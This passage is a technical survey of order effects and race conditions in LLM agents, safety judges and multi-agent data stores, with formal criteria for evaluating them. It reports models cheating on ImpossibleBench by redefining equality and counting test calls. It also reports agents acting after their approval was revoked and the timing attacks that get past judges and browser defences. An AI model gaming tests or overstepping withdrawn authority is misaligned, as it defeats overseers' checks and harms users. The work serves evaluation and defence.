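The tasks in *ChronosAttack* have no correct answers, so the target rates show how far a model's choice can move but can't be read as error rates. The experiments also replayed tool results in different orders instead of delaying live tools, so they don't show whether those orders could occur in a deployed system. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the table.

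In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked fifteen models which of two labels was more common among 2,000 short items. One label applied to 1,100 items and the other to 900, so the right answer was the same in any order. Two models mostly ran out of output space. For each of the other thirteen, accuracy differed by 40 to 91 points between the best and worst of seven arrangements, and most did best when the items with the majority label came first. An agent rarely reads 2,000 results at once, but the effect was still visible with 100 items.

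More capable models are less sensitive to order. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) gave 18 models the same material in six orders per question. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed its answer on 13.4% of questions, and every model changed some answers. Some of this variation was sampling noise. On medical questions with retrieved passages, two Gemini models changed their answers on 20% and 21% of questions across six orders, and on 11% and 15% when given the same order six times.

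Bounite and Iklassov tested seven models as judges that read a policy, a conversation and a proposed tool call, then allow the call, block it or refer it to the user. They presented 98 proposals, each with the same evidence in different orders. Six of the judges changed their decision on 17 to 91% of the proposals. When the same order was repeated, these judges changed their decision on at most 4 of 97. Of the proposals that a judge did not allow in the standard order, it allowed 71 to 86% in at least one random order. The seventh judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed its decision on only 7 proposals, each time between allowing and blocking. The proposals had no reference decisions, so these figures measure consistency, not correctness. Even so, a test in one order would overstate how reliably such a judge stops an action.

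One remedy is to ask the judge three times, in three random orders, and act only if all three answers agree. This reduced the rate of contradictory decisions on the same proposal from 3–47%, depending on the judge, to 0–2%. But the judges then gave no decision on 5–65% of proposals.

Small effects can also build up over a run. Liu and colleagues tested ten models on web tasks of at least five steps, varying the order of the options. They compared each model's average success rate with a stricter rate, which counted a task as a success only if the model succeeded in every order tried. For the most robust model, the stricter rate was 88.8% of the average rate at the first step and 53.8% by the fifth.

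### Acting before all the results arrive

In the cases so far, the model had all the evidence before its final decision. If a harness lets the model act sooner, the order also determines which results it has when it acts. *Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that delegate work to sub-agents, includes a barrier mode and a mode that delivers at most one new result per model call while the main agent keeps working.

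Ren and colleagues measured how the order of tool results affects search agents. Each agent received a question and six documents, one at a time, and could run one search. The six didn't include a document the agent needed, but a good query would find it. One question compared the death dates of film directors. In one run, a page naming the director K. Subash arrived early, and the agent used its search to find his biography. In another run, the page came too late, and the agent used its search to find out who the director was. The agent learned his name in both runs, but it had the date and answered correctly only in the first.

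Ren and colleagues ran every question in eight orders, twice per order. Let x_π0 and x_π1 be the sets of documents that the two runs of order π retrieved, and x_σ0 and x_σ1 the sets for order σ. The distance d is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. Their estimate of the order effect is

½[d(x_π0, x_σ1) + d(x_π1, x_σ0)] − ½[d(x_π0, x_π1) + d(x_σ0, x_σ1)]

The first half is the disagreement between the two orders, and the second half is the disagreement between repeats of the same order. If both runs of π retrieve the biography and both runs of σ retrieve unrelated film pages, the estimate is 1 − 0 = 1. If one of the σ runs retrieves the biography instead, the estimate is ½ − ½ = 0. The first ½ is the average of the two comparisons between orders, one of which gives 1 and the other 0. The second ½ is the average of the two comparisons within orders, which give 1 for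 the σ runs, because they differ completely, and 0 for the π runs, because they are identical. Four runs are too few to show much, so Ren and colleagues average over many pairs of orders and 100 or 200 questions.

This excess is smaller than the difference in probability that produces it. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p in one order and q in the other, independent runs have an expected excess of (p − q)². If an unsafe action has probability 0.5 in one order and 0.6 in the other, the expected excess is only one percentage point, which a test could easily miss. An excess of 24 points corresponds to probabilities about 49 points apart. Ren and colleagues also show that their estimate can average zero for an agent whose decisions depend on the order, because each repeat has its own marker in the prompt and the order may have opposite effects with different markers. A safety evaluator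 should therefore also compare how often the unsafe outcome occurs in each order.

When agents had to decide after two documents, the sets they retrieved disagreed more between runs with different document orders than between runs with the same order. The excess was 11.6 to 23.8 points across eight combinations of model and task, and 24.4 points in a further run with GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that waited for all six documents showed little excess. Sorting the first two documents into a fixed order hardly helped, because the agents still lacked the documents that had yet to arrive. On one set of questions, the excess was 21.7 points with sorting and 21.6 without.

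The order in which documents arrived still affected the agents' next steps after all six had arrived. Ren and colleagues found that the searches the agents proposed at that point led to sets of results that disagreed by 5.5 to 14.7 points more between runs with different orders than between runs with the same order. This happened because each agent had its own notes and search results by then. A barrier placed just before the final answer therefore comes too late to remove the effect of order.

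In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna could search a second time. Agents that had searched early were more sensitive to timing than those that had waited, with an excess over everything retrieved of 10.4 points compared with 2.4. The early searchers were also slightly more accurate (43.6% compared with 40.9%), so accuracy alone would not have revealed their greater sensitivity.

### Invariance without waiting for everything

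An operator might want an agent that acts after reading two documents but behaves the same whichever two arrive first. Ren and colleagues prove that this requirement can make the agent fail more often. Suppose there are four possible packets of documents. All four contain the same two background documents, and each also contains documents that identify a missing item, which is different in each packet. If the background documents arrive first, the agent can't tell the packets apart, so it must search the same way for all four. To behave the same in every order, it must also search that way when the identifying documents arrive first, even though it then knows what to look for. If one search can find only one of the four items, the agent fails at least three quarters of the time on average.

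If there are k packets and the search can find at most b of the missing items, the average failure probability is at least 1 − b/k. If the agent's decision probabilities can differ by up to ε between the background case and each revealing case, this bound falls to 1 − b/k − ε.

In their method, Confluent Evidence Acquisition, the agent waits for particular documents instead of a fixed number. Before delivery begins, a plan splits the question into subquestions and assigns each document to one of them. The agent starts on a subquestion once all its documents have arrived, reads them in a fixed order and keeps separate notes. If two subquestions both need the only available search, a priority set in advance determines which gets it. A final step combines the partial answers in a fixed order.

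Ren and colleagues prove that the decisions, the searches carried out and the final answer then have the same joint distribution for every delivery order. The proof assumes a fixed plan, a search engine that always returns the same documents for the same query, and a model whose response distribution depends only on the request. The last assumption could fail on a shared server if the schedule changes how the server batches requests. The proof doesn't cover tools that change shared data, where a different order can change the results themselves.

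In tests, the method reduced the excess disagreement from 21.5 points to −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 24.4 to −0.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The priority rule was essential. When subquestions often competed and the search went to the first one to finish, the excess rose by 21.6 points, even though each subquestion's own query was as stable as before.

The gain over a plain barrier was modest. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the first partial decision came 8.7 seconds earlier, but the final answer came only 0.8 seconds earlier (26.5 seconds instead of 27.3). When a model wrote the plans, only 38, 5 and 8 out of 100 questions in the three benchmarks had two independent subquestions. For the rest, the method waits for every document, as a barrier does. With these plans, the agent was nearly invariant to the order of results, but its accuracy was only between 27 and 51%.

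## Race conditions when agents share data with other programs

An agent that writes to shared data can damage things that other people and programs rely on. Those people and programs can also change data after the agent has read it.

### Four kinds of race

| Kind of race | Trace | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stale check | An agent reads the trip date, 14 June. The user changes it to 21 June. The agent books a flight for 14 June. | The booking contradicts the current plan |
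| Lost update | Agents A and B both read a list containing x. A saves the list as x, a. B saves it as x, b. | A's item disappears |
| Corrected plan | A planner reads an order and stores a shipping plan. The customer cancels. Another agent finds the stored plan and ships the goods. | A cancelled order goes out |
| Effects out of order | An agent asks for a new database and then for live traffic to it. Both calls start together, and the second finishes first. | Customers reach a database that doesn't exist yet |

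The flight example comes from Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, and has the same structure as the invoice order C-R-P. An agent can still rely on a stale check after confirming that the data is unchanged. Santos-Grueiro describes an agent that prepares a software deployment before the owner revokes the deployment's only approval. A version check on the software and its target still passes because neither has changed.

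Santos-Grueiro also examined 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from three agent products. In five, an approval stayed in force after something it relied on had changed, such as a script. The other twelve were authorisation failures but not races, because nothing had changed and the approval had never covered what the agent did. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a patched flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code in which the use came before the check, so the program could run code from an unfamiliar project before the user had said whether to trust it.

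In the lost-update trace, the list would have kept both items if A and B had taken turns. The run is therefore not serializable, meaning that no one-at-a-time order of the two tasks gives the same result. The list would also have kept both items if each agent had asked the service to append one item instead of replacing the whole list. But *CoAgent* (2026) points out that repeating an overwrite is harmless, while repeating an append creates a second entry. A harness that retries an append after a timeout could therefore add the same item twice.

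Khan measured lost updates in Letta, a framework that lets several agents share a block of memory. In each of six rounds, four agents read a shared plan at the same time, and each added its next step. Of the 24 additions, 18 disappeared, as expected if only the last write in each round survives.

Khan also reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. A bug report from May 2026 describes a to-do list that was visible while the agent worked but vanished when the run finished. A later step had passed on an empty value for the list, and LangGraph, the framework deer-flow runs on, replaces the old value with the latest write by default. Khan's reproduction used no language model and lost both test items, so this loss can happen without unlucky timing. A rule for merging writes preserved both items, but the fix conflicted with another component that declared the same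 field with a different type.

*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes the shipping case. The second agent can have the newest versions of both the plan and the order and still be wrong, because the plan was based on an older version of the order. Chen and colleagues revised one requirement after the planning step in each of 30 five-agent workflows. An executor that only refreshed its data acted on the outdated plan all 30 times. Their system, PlanFence, stores with each plan the versions of the inputs used to make it. Just before the action, it compares them with the current versions and requests one new plan if they differ. PlanFence completed all 30 workflows correctly, but it does not check inputs that the developer forgets to declare.

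Khan tested a related case, in which a supervising model retracts a plan after another agent has acted on it. Three models each supervised 200 sessions. One never retracted a plan, and the others did so in 15.5% and 44.5% of sessions, or 120 times in total. Work based on the retracted plan survived every time in a runtime without a safeguard, and never in one that cancels everything derived from a retracted plan. Both results follow from how the runtimes work, so the experiment is more informative about how often such retractions happen.

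To test whether effects could occur out of order, Khan used LangGraph's standard tool-running component, which starts all the calls in one model response together. The task had five steps: create a database, update its structure, load data, build an index and open it to live traffic. GPT-4o-mini requested several steps at once in all 30 trials, and their effects occurred out of order in 22, including all 18 trials in which it requested all five steps together. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one step at a time and never triggered the fault.

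The tools were simulated with different delays, and equal delays produced no reordering, so 22 in 30 is not a rate to expect in deployment. But the component listed results in call order in every response with several calls, so the transcript showed the right order even when the effects had happened in the wrong one. Running the calls one at a time in the requested order removed the fault.

### Thinking time widens the window

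Ordinary programs have these races too, but an agent usually leaves much more time between reading and acting. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks, from the moment it received a screenshot to the resulting click or keystroke. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. The model call takes up most of such a gap. Lilienthal and Hong's fused tools shortened the gap between check and use by about 96% by removing the model call from it.

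*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for concurrency control in multi-agent systems, gives a coding example. One agent reads a file of shared functions and starts planning a program that will import them. Meanwhile, another agent changes the file, and the import breaks.

The window can also last longer than one model call. *CoAgent* notes that a value stays in the agent's context as the agent first read it, so the agent treats it as current in every later step. A harness can avoid this by replacing the old value with the current one before each model call, as Letta does with its shared memory. But the agents in Khan's test still overwrote each other's changes, because the memory could change while a model was generating its answer.

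A more capable model could read the data again before acting, but current models often don't. In Santos-Grueiro's service tasks, all five models usually completed the unauthorised action when they weren't notified of the change, even where one of their tools would have revealed it.

### Possible races and triggered races

TOCTOU-Bench is a benchmark of 66 AgentDojo tasks that Lilienthal and Hong labelled by hand. Each of the 56 race labels means that a bad order is possible, not that harm was observed.

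They then tried three defences with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage risky sequences only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, probably because the explicit tasks left the agent little choice of tools. An automatic monitor, which judged pairs of tools by their descriptions, detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference sequences and 14% in the agent's own plans. The third defence was tool fusing.

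With all three defences, the share of executed trajectories with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to about five. These figures are hard to reconcile with the hand labels, which marked 55 of the 66 plans as vulnerable. The 12% may count only the vulnerabilities the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 plans is also about eight. If so, both percentages leave out most of the vulnerable plans.

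A later study of browser agents, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), triggered the bad orders deliberately. It tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed web pages and five real sites. The constructed pages changed on a fixed schedule, after the agent had looked and before it acted. In one case, the agent was told to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was deciding.

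Seven of the ten agents clicked at screen coordinates, so they clicked on any pop-up that covered the intended button. The other three identified page elements by name or structure and avoided these errors. But all ten failed whenever a price or stock level changed or a time limit expired, because the right button was still there and only the facts behind the decision had changed.

Some of these failures are much worse than others. Buying the $700 ticket breaks the user's limit, while an expired password only prevents a login. In two of the real-site cases, the failure is an outdated price in a report. Because the schedules are fixed, the results show what agents do when events happen in a bad order, but not how often that occurs.

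### Khan's catalogue and its measurements

Khan's catalogue contains five anomalies. In stale generation, the general form of the stale check, an agent commits work based on a value that another agent has since changed. In a causal cascade, work based on a retracted result survives. The database example is a case of tool-effect reordering. In the phantom-tool anomaly, an agent plans to use a tool that somebody removes before the call. In a split view, which can occur only if the store keeps several copies of the same data, two agents read different copies.

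Khan wrote the first four in TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of states and steps, and used a program called a model checker to search small systems for examples. For stale generation, two agents and one shared value are enough:

1. Agent 2 reads the value at time 0 and finds it empty.
2. Agent 1 writes a new value at time 1.
3. Agent 2 commits its work at time 2, still relying on the empty value.

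In general, stale generation occurs when

read time of agent 2 < write time of agent 1 < commit time of agent 2

and the value read differs from the value written. Agent 2's reading was correct at time 0, so a rule that every read must return the current value does not exclude this trace. The value also has to stay the same until the commit.

A fault found in a small system can also occur in larger ones, because the extra agents can stay idle. But a search that finds no fault with two agents cannot rule out one that needs three.

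To see whether real models produce stale generation, Khan ran GPT-4o agents through three workloads, with 100 sessions of each.

| Workload | What the agents do | Sessions with stale generation |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and execute | One agent writes a plan, then another carries it out | 1% |
| Triage | Three agents report, prioritise and resolve a ticket | 35% |
| Edit and review | Both agents read a document before either changes it | 100% |

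Khan engineered the two extremes to check that the detector could tell the workloads apart, so the figures do not estimate how common the problem is. The one case in plan-and-execute probably occurred because the model's random choices led an agent to reread the plan without being instructed to, which created an order that the workload's designer meant to exclude.

Khan also looked at workloads modelled on published framework examples. Stale generation appeared in 90 of 100 sessions where the agents shared an editable workspace, and in none of 500 sessions where they did not. It appeared in none of 600 recorded runs from MAST-Data, a public collection of agent traces, but few of those runs had agents reading and then changing shared data. An evaluator can therefore learn much about the risk from how a system stores its data, before running any tests.

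### When a stale reading changes the decision

Khan's formal model assumes that a language model's output is determined by its input. The detector compares the value the agent read with the value another agent wrote later, and reports stale generation if they differ. It does not show whether the agent would have acted differently with the newer value. If the assumption held, one more run with the newer value would show this. But a real model samples its output, so the decision could change by chance, or stay the same even though its probability changed.

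The assumption matters for judging whether a detected anomaly has a consequence. Khan measured this by giving agents the same prompt with the stale value and with the fresh one, and the results depended on the agent's role. Khan's proofs about the detector and the safeguards do not rely on the assumption, because they apply to recorded histories regardless of what produced them.

| Agent | Decisions that changed with the fresh value |
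|---|---|
| Reviewer assessing the document | 43 of 43 |
| Engineer resolving a ticket | 18 of 33 |
| Editor writing new text | 0 of 100 |

In the edit-and-review workload, only 43 of the 143 detected anomalies (30%) made a difference. Another language model judged the engineer's and editor's answers, and its judgments matched a human reader's on 59 of 60 samples. An evaluator who repeats this test should run each prompt several times with the same value to measure how often the decision changes by chance.

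A detected anomaly is therefore weaker evidence of harm than a broken safety rule. For example, a payment made after the revocation counts as unsafe regardless of what the agent would otherwise have done.

### What prevention costs

Khan compared two standard methods from databases. With locking, an agent reserves data before reading it, and the store rejects any operation that conflicts with the reservation. With snapshot isolation, agents reserve nothing, and the store rejects a write if something the agent read has since changed. The table shows the share of sessions with stale generation in a new set of GPT-4o runs.

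| Method | Plan and execute | Triage | Edit and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Locking | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Snapshot isolation | 0% | 3% | 0% |

The remaining 3% came from an agent that read an early version of the ticket and passed on its conclusion without writing anything. The store had no write to check, so it accepted the operation. A stricter version, serializable snapshot isolation, also checks operations that only read, so it catches these cases.

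Locking raised the cost per session most in the triage workload, where several agents wait for the same data. The increase there was about 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and locking made little difference on the other two workloads. Snapshot isolation used about 8% more tokens on plan-and-execute, with no clear increase elsewhere. In a separate test with heavy competition for the same data, each rejected write led to roughly one extra model response, so a 10% rejection rate raises the bill by about 11%.

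These figures leave out work that never reaches the store. In edit-and-review, both methods discarded the reviewer's contribution in every session. The data stayed consistent, but nobody received the review. This is a milder version of the failure in which an agent satisfies the invoice rule by never paying.

### Shorter windows and closed windows

Jiang and colleagues built a defence that watches the web page while the agent thinks and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. One of the ten agents had failed in all 14 cases, but after they added the defence, it did not fail in any of ten runs of each case. Warning the agent in its prompt to be careful about page changes did not measurably help, since the agent had no newer view of the page to act on. The defence can also stop an agent for harmless changes, such as a new advertisement.

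About 0.13 seconds still pass between the final check and the click. Jiang and colleagues tested this window by timing page changes to fall within it. An attacker who always used the same delay succeeded in 2 of 1,000 attempts, and one who chose delays at random succeeded in 3 of 1,000. At a 0.2% success rate per attempt, there would be no failures in ten runs 98% of the time, so the clean result in the main test is expected. At that rate, an attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts would have about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

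The criterion determines whether the shorter window makes the agent safe. The table applies the average gaps that Lilienthal and Hong measured, without and with fused tools, to the invoice agent that never errs. It assumes one revocation at a random moment in an eight-hour day. The last column describes a payment system that checks the approval and pays in one indivisible step.

| Criterion | 1.70-second gap | 0.07-second gap | No gap |
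|---|---|---|---|
| One safe path | passes | passes | passes |
| 1,000 sampled runs, none unsafe | passes 94% of the time | passes 99.8% of the time | passes |
| Every order | fails | fails | passes |

The shorter gap reduces the expected number of unsafe payments in 100,000 such runs from about six to 0.24. But C-R-P can still occur, and the agent still pays whenever it does, so the worst-order failure probability stays at 1. The lower rate may be enough if the company is only concerned about accidental changes and can tolerate an occasional bad payment. It is poor protection against somebody who can choose when the change happens or try many times.

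To close the window, the system that carries out the action must check authority in the same indivisible step. Santos-Grueiro built such a check and tested it on agents that fix software and publish the result. When the owner revoked permission to publish to the live service, a system that checked only the software's version let through all twelve unauthorised publications by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The new check let none through. In eleven of the twelve cases where it refused, the agents continued the task by publishing to a test server for which they had separate permission. The check itself added less than a millisecond on average.

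This guarantee holds only if every protected action passes through the check and the policy lists every relevant fact. If one service holds the approval and another holds the data, the approval service must issue a single-use permit that the data service consumes as it writes. PlanFence gives a weaker guarantee because the plan's inputs can still change between PlanFence's last query and the action.

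Browsers offer no general way to check a condition and click in one step. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a browser could accept an action together with a condition, such as the button being the same one the agent checked, and carry out the action only if the condition still holds. A shop's server could similarly refuse an order if the current price exceeds the limit sent with it.

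## Passing because one safe path exists

The invoice agent passes the one-safe-path criterion no matter how long it waits between checking and paying, because C-P-R (check, pay, revoke) is always possible. A company deciding whether to let the agent pay invoices therefore learns little from the pass. But one run can settle other questions, such as whether anyone could pass a test or whether an agent is capable of something dangerous.

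### "Some path" and "all paths"

*Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) describes a notation for such statements called computation tree logic. The possible runs of a system form a tree whose root is the starting state. The branches at each state lead to its possible next states, and each path from the root is one possible run. A formula begins with E (on some path) or A (on all paths), followed by G (at every state) or F (at some state, now or later).

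Let v mean "the agent has paid a vendor after that vendor's approval was revoked". The state has to include whether v is true, because otherwise C-P-R and C-R-P end in the same state. For an invoice agent that never makes a mistake, the four combinations give these results.

| Formula | Meaning | True of the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| EG ¬v | On some path, v never becomes true | Yes, on C-P-R |
| AG ¬v | On every path, v never becomes true | No, because of C-R-P |
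| EF v | On some path, v becomes true | Yes, on C-R-P |
| AF v | On every path, v becomes true | No, because of C-P-R |

In computation tree logic (CTL), the one-safe-path criterion is EG ¬v, which means that at least one path never reaches harm (v). The every-order criterion is AG ¬v, which means that no path reaches harm. EG ¬v is false exactly when AF v is true, so the one-safe-path criterion rejects an agent only if every path eventually leads to harm.

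### The case for accepting one safe run

The best argument for the criterion starts from fairness. Nobody should reject an agent for harm it could not have avoided, and one safe run proves that harm was avoidable with this model, harness and set of tools. The developer can then make deployment follow the safe run by fixing the order of events or by repeating the task until a run goes well.

But a safe run proves that harm was avoidable only in its own order. C-P-R is no evidence about C-R-P, where the agent reads the same prompt and the approval has already gone. An evaluator who takes the fairness argument seriously would ask for a safe run in each order:

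∀ s ∈ S, ∃ ω: Safe(s, ω)

This is stricter than the one-safe-path criterion, and the invoice agent that never errs fails it.

The argument also assumes that someone on the agent's side can make the safe order happen. A developer can sometimes do this through the harness settings. For example, running calls one at a time keeps a payment from overtaking an earlier update to the vendor's bank details, so this race no longer keeps the agent from meeting the every-order criterion. But a developer can't use a harness setting to control when a colleague revokes an approval.

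Repeating the task helps only if the failed attempts do no harm. A developer can delete a bad software patch before anyone uses it, but once an agent has paid a forger, the money has left the account.

### What a possibility reveals about a system and about a model of it

Lamport (1998), in *Proving Possibility Properties*, questions the value of proving that a user can press q on a keyboard and that a q may then appear on the screen. It matters more that a q appears only if the user typed one, which is a safety property, and that a typed q eventually appears, which is a liveness property.

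Lamport's note on *Proving Possibility Properties* adds the example of a cash machine, which must give money to a customer who presses the right buttons. People may state this requirement as "it should be possible for a customer to withdraw money", but that is possible even for someone without an account, if a meteorite hits the machine. Similarly, the invoice agent can pay safely, but whether it does depends on when the colleague acts.

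Lamport found a use for checking that something is possible after learning that Bob Kurshan regularly did so. Such checks can reveal errors in the mathematical model engineers use to reason about a system. If nobody can ever press a button in a model of the cash machine, a proof that the machine never pays out wrongly is worthless. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) recommends a simple check. After a tool confirms that two processes are never in their critical sections together, the engineer should use it to check whether "no process is ever in its critical section" also holds in every reachable state. If it does, the program is safe only because no process ever enters its critical section.

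A test bench is also a model of deployment, so the same check applies. Suppose an evaluator's script for revoking the vendor's approval contains the wrong vendor number. Every run is safe, and the agent passes even the strictest criterion. To catch the mistake, the evaluator can run a scripted agent that pays at a chosen moment. This run should confirm that C-R-P can occur on the bench and that the grader marks it unsafe. A second scripted run, in the order C-P-R, should receive full credit. These runs test the bench and give no evidence about the agent.

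### Checking that a test has a legitimate solution

A reference solution serves the same purpose in a coding benchmark. If a solution known to be correct fails the tests, the fault lies in the tests or their environment. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, used reference solutions to confirm that ordinary tasks were solvable and altered ones were not. They started from SWE-bench, a set of real software repair tasks that includes the original patches, and removed the tasks whose patch failed in their environment.

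They then had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written specification. Some alterations changed one expected value, and others added a test that contradicted an existing one. In an example from LiveCodeBench, their other source of tasks, a function should count certain integers between 10 and 20. The correct answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3.

An alteration was valid only if both the original patch and an empty patch failed the altered task. This check removed 8.8% of the single-value alterations to SWE-bench and 3.4% of the contradictory ones. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so its altered tasks were not checked this way.

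Any agent that passes an altered task must have violated the specification. GPT-5 passed 76% of the single-value SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the contradictory ones, although its instructions were to stop and explain any faulty test. Checking solvability by running agents until one passes would have certified most of these impossible tasks as solvable, so somebody has to inspect the passing run or supply a trusted solution.

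Every altered task still has a safe run, in which the agent writes correct code and fails the test. What it lacks is a run that is both safe and successful by the grader's standard. A solvability check therefore has to ask for both:

∃ s ∈ S, ∃ ω: Safe(s, ω) and Credited(s, ω)

The same problem can arise with invoices. If the revocation comes first, no safe run contains a payment, so an agent cannot pass safely if the grader gives credit only for paying. The grader should also give credit for withholding the payment.

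Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by submitting a flag that asked for human intervention. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The agents had a safe option in every one of these runs but did not always take it.

### May and must testing

De Nicola and Hennessy (1984), in *Testing Equivalences for Processes*, defined may and must testing. A process *may* satisfy a test if at least one run succeeds, and *must* satisfy it if every run succeeds. A run that goes on forever without succeeding counts as a failure.

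For invoices, a run succeeds if it finishes without a forbidden payment. If we ignore the model's own mistakes, each of three systems produces one of the three possible sets.

| System | Result set | May satisfy | Must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment service checks the approval and pays in one indivisible step | {⊤} | yes | yes |
| A careful agent checks and then pays | {⊤, ⊥} | yes | no |
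| The agent pays without checking, after an earlier revocation | {⊥} | no | no |

May testing ranks the careful agent equal to the indivisible payment service, while must testing ranks it equal to the agent that never checks. The blog post *Thirty-five years of "Testing Equivalences for Processes" (TCS edition)* (2019) describes possible failure as immaterial under may testing and catastrophic under must testing. De Nicola and Hennessy also combined the two into a third ranking, which distinguishes all three systems. Developers can use both results together, because a system that may pass but need not could have a race condition, while one that can never pass has a more basic fault.

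Computer scientists call the nondeterminism in may testing "angelic" because it treats every open choice as if something friendly made it. An evaluator testing an agent has to find out who or what actually makes each choice.

### Who controls the choice

In automated planning research, the agent chooses its actions, but the environment determines which of an action's possible effects occurs. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) calls a plan weak if it has some chance of reaching its goal and strong if it is guaranteed to. *Principles of AI Planning* (Helmert and Nebel, 2007) compares the environment to an opponent in a game, which makes a strong plan a winning strategy.

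Let π stand for everything the developer can fix, including the instructions, the tools and the harness settings. Let S_π be the schedules that remain reachable under π. The counterpart of a strong plan is then

∃ π, ∀ s ∈ S_π, ∀ ω: Safe(π, s, ω)

"There exists" applies only to what the developer controls, and the result has to be safe whatever happens after that. The formulas EG and EF do not distinguish between a branch that the agent picks and a branch that a stranger picks.

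| Open choice | Who or what settles it | Is one safe option enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The order of two calls from one response | The developer, through the harness | Yes, once the harness enforces it |
| Which of several draft patches to use | The developer, with a reliable check | Yes, if the other drafts have no effect |
| The moment of the revocation | A colleague | No |
| The delay of a tool result | The network, or an attacker | No |
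| The model's random choices | Chance | No, but the developer can try to make bad ones rare |

When checking and paying are separate tools, the invoice agent has only a weak plan, because it cannot tell C-P-R from C-R-P. A payment tool that rechecks the approval and pays in one indivisible step gives the developer a strong plan for avoiding forbidden payments.

### pass@k

Coding is a field where one success is often enough. If an agent writes several patches and a reliable check identifies a good one, the developer can throw the rest away. A common measure for this situation is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

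pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An evaluator usually doesn't know p, but has n recorded runs of a task, of which c succeeded. The estimate for any k up to n is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With ten runs and two successes, there are 120 groups of three runs, and 56 of them contain no success. The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all the tasks.

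As k grows, pass@k approaches 100% for any agent that can succeed. An agent that succeeds in 1% of runs has a pass@300 of about 95%. If success means a safe run, pass@k with a very large k becomes the one-safe-path criterion, at least for the orders that the test bench can produce.

In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe pass@k, the share of tasks an agent passes in at least one of k runs, as a measure of the agent's capability ceiling. They ran agents three times per task on simulated office services and injected errors or delays of two to four seconds into up to 60% of service calls. These faults reduced Claude Opus 4.6's consistency much more than its chance of succeeding at least once. Its pass@3 fell only from about 81% to 77%, while the share of tasks it passed in all three runs (pass^3) fell from about 71% to 56.5%.

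The gap between the two questions can be even larger for payments. When the invoice agent waits an hour for a signature, each payment has a one-in-eight chance of being unsafe. Over three independent invoices, the chance of at least one safe payment is 99.8%, which is the agent's pass@3. But the company needs to know the chance of at least one unsafe payment, which is 33%.

### When one harmful run is enough

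In a test for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a server, success is the harmful outcome. If h means "the agent has broken in", the evaluator wants to know whether EF h is true, meaning that at least one path leads to a break-in. One genuine break-in proves this, but failed attempts can't disprove it, however many there are. Asking about "some path" is lenient when testing for safe behaviour but strict here, because the agent is cleared only if AG ¬h holds, meaning that no path leads to a break-in.

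The standard fits the threat because a person who misuses an agent controls many of the choices and can rewrite the prompt, repeat the attempt and keep whatever works. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 200 chance of success, 1,000 attempts will produce at least one success more than 99% of the time. When success is defined as harm, pass@k is the probability that someone who makes k attempts will cause harm at least once.

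In some ImpossibleBench runs, the model redefined equality so that every comparison in the test came out true. In others, its code counted how often the test had called a function and used the count to return different answers to the same input. One such transcript shows that a model can devise the trick, however rarely it does so.

A lack of harmful runs is much weaker evidence. Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1% by using stricter instructions. At that rate, ten independent runs would contain no cheating about 90% of the time. An evaluator who tried only the stricter instructions could easily conclude that the model was unable to cheat.

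A harmful run also needs checking before it counts as evidence of an ability, because a misconfigured grader or a password left in the test files can make a break-in look skillful. The run also shows that ability only under the test's conditions. When Zhong and colleagues hid the test files from the agents, successful cheating fell almost to zero.

### Keeping a recovery possible

A further requirement combines "all paths" with "some path". It demands that a recovery remain possible from every state the system can reach:

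AG EF r

For the invoice agent, let r mean that no vendor is holding money from a forbidden payment. In his 1998 paper, Lamport defines this kind of requirement for whole runs. After any finite beginning of a run the system allows, r must become true in at least one allowed continuation.

The requirement rules out traps (states with no path to recovery), which the one-safe-path criterion allows. Suppose the agent has paid a revoked vendor. If the company can always recall the transfer, a path to recovery still exists. If transfers are final and nobody can recover the money another way, there is no such path and the system fails. It also fails if the bank accepts recalls for only one day, because the system can reach the second day with the money still missing.

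Planners use the same idea in strong cyclic plans, Cimatti and colleagues' term for plans that work by trial and error. *Fully Observable Non-deterministic Planning as Assumption-Based Reactive Synthesis* (D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina, 2018) defines such a plan as one under which the goal stays reachable from every state the plan can lead to. An agent that keeps sending a recall request until the bank accepts it follows such a plan, as long as acceptance always remains possible.

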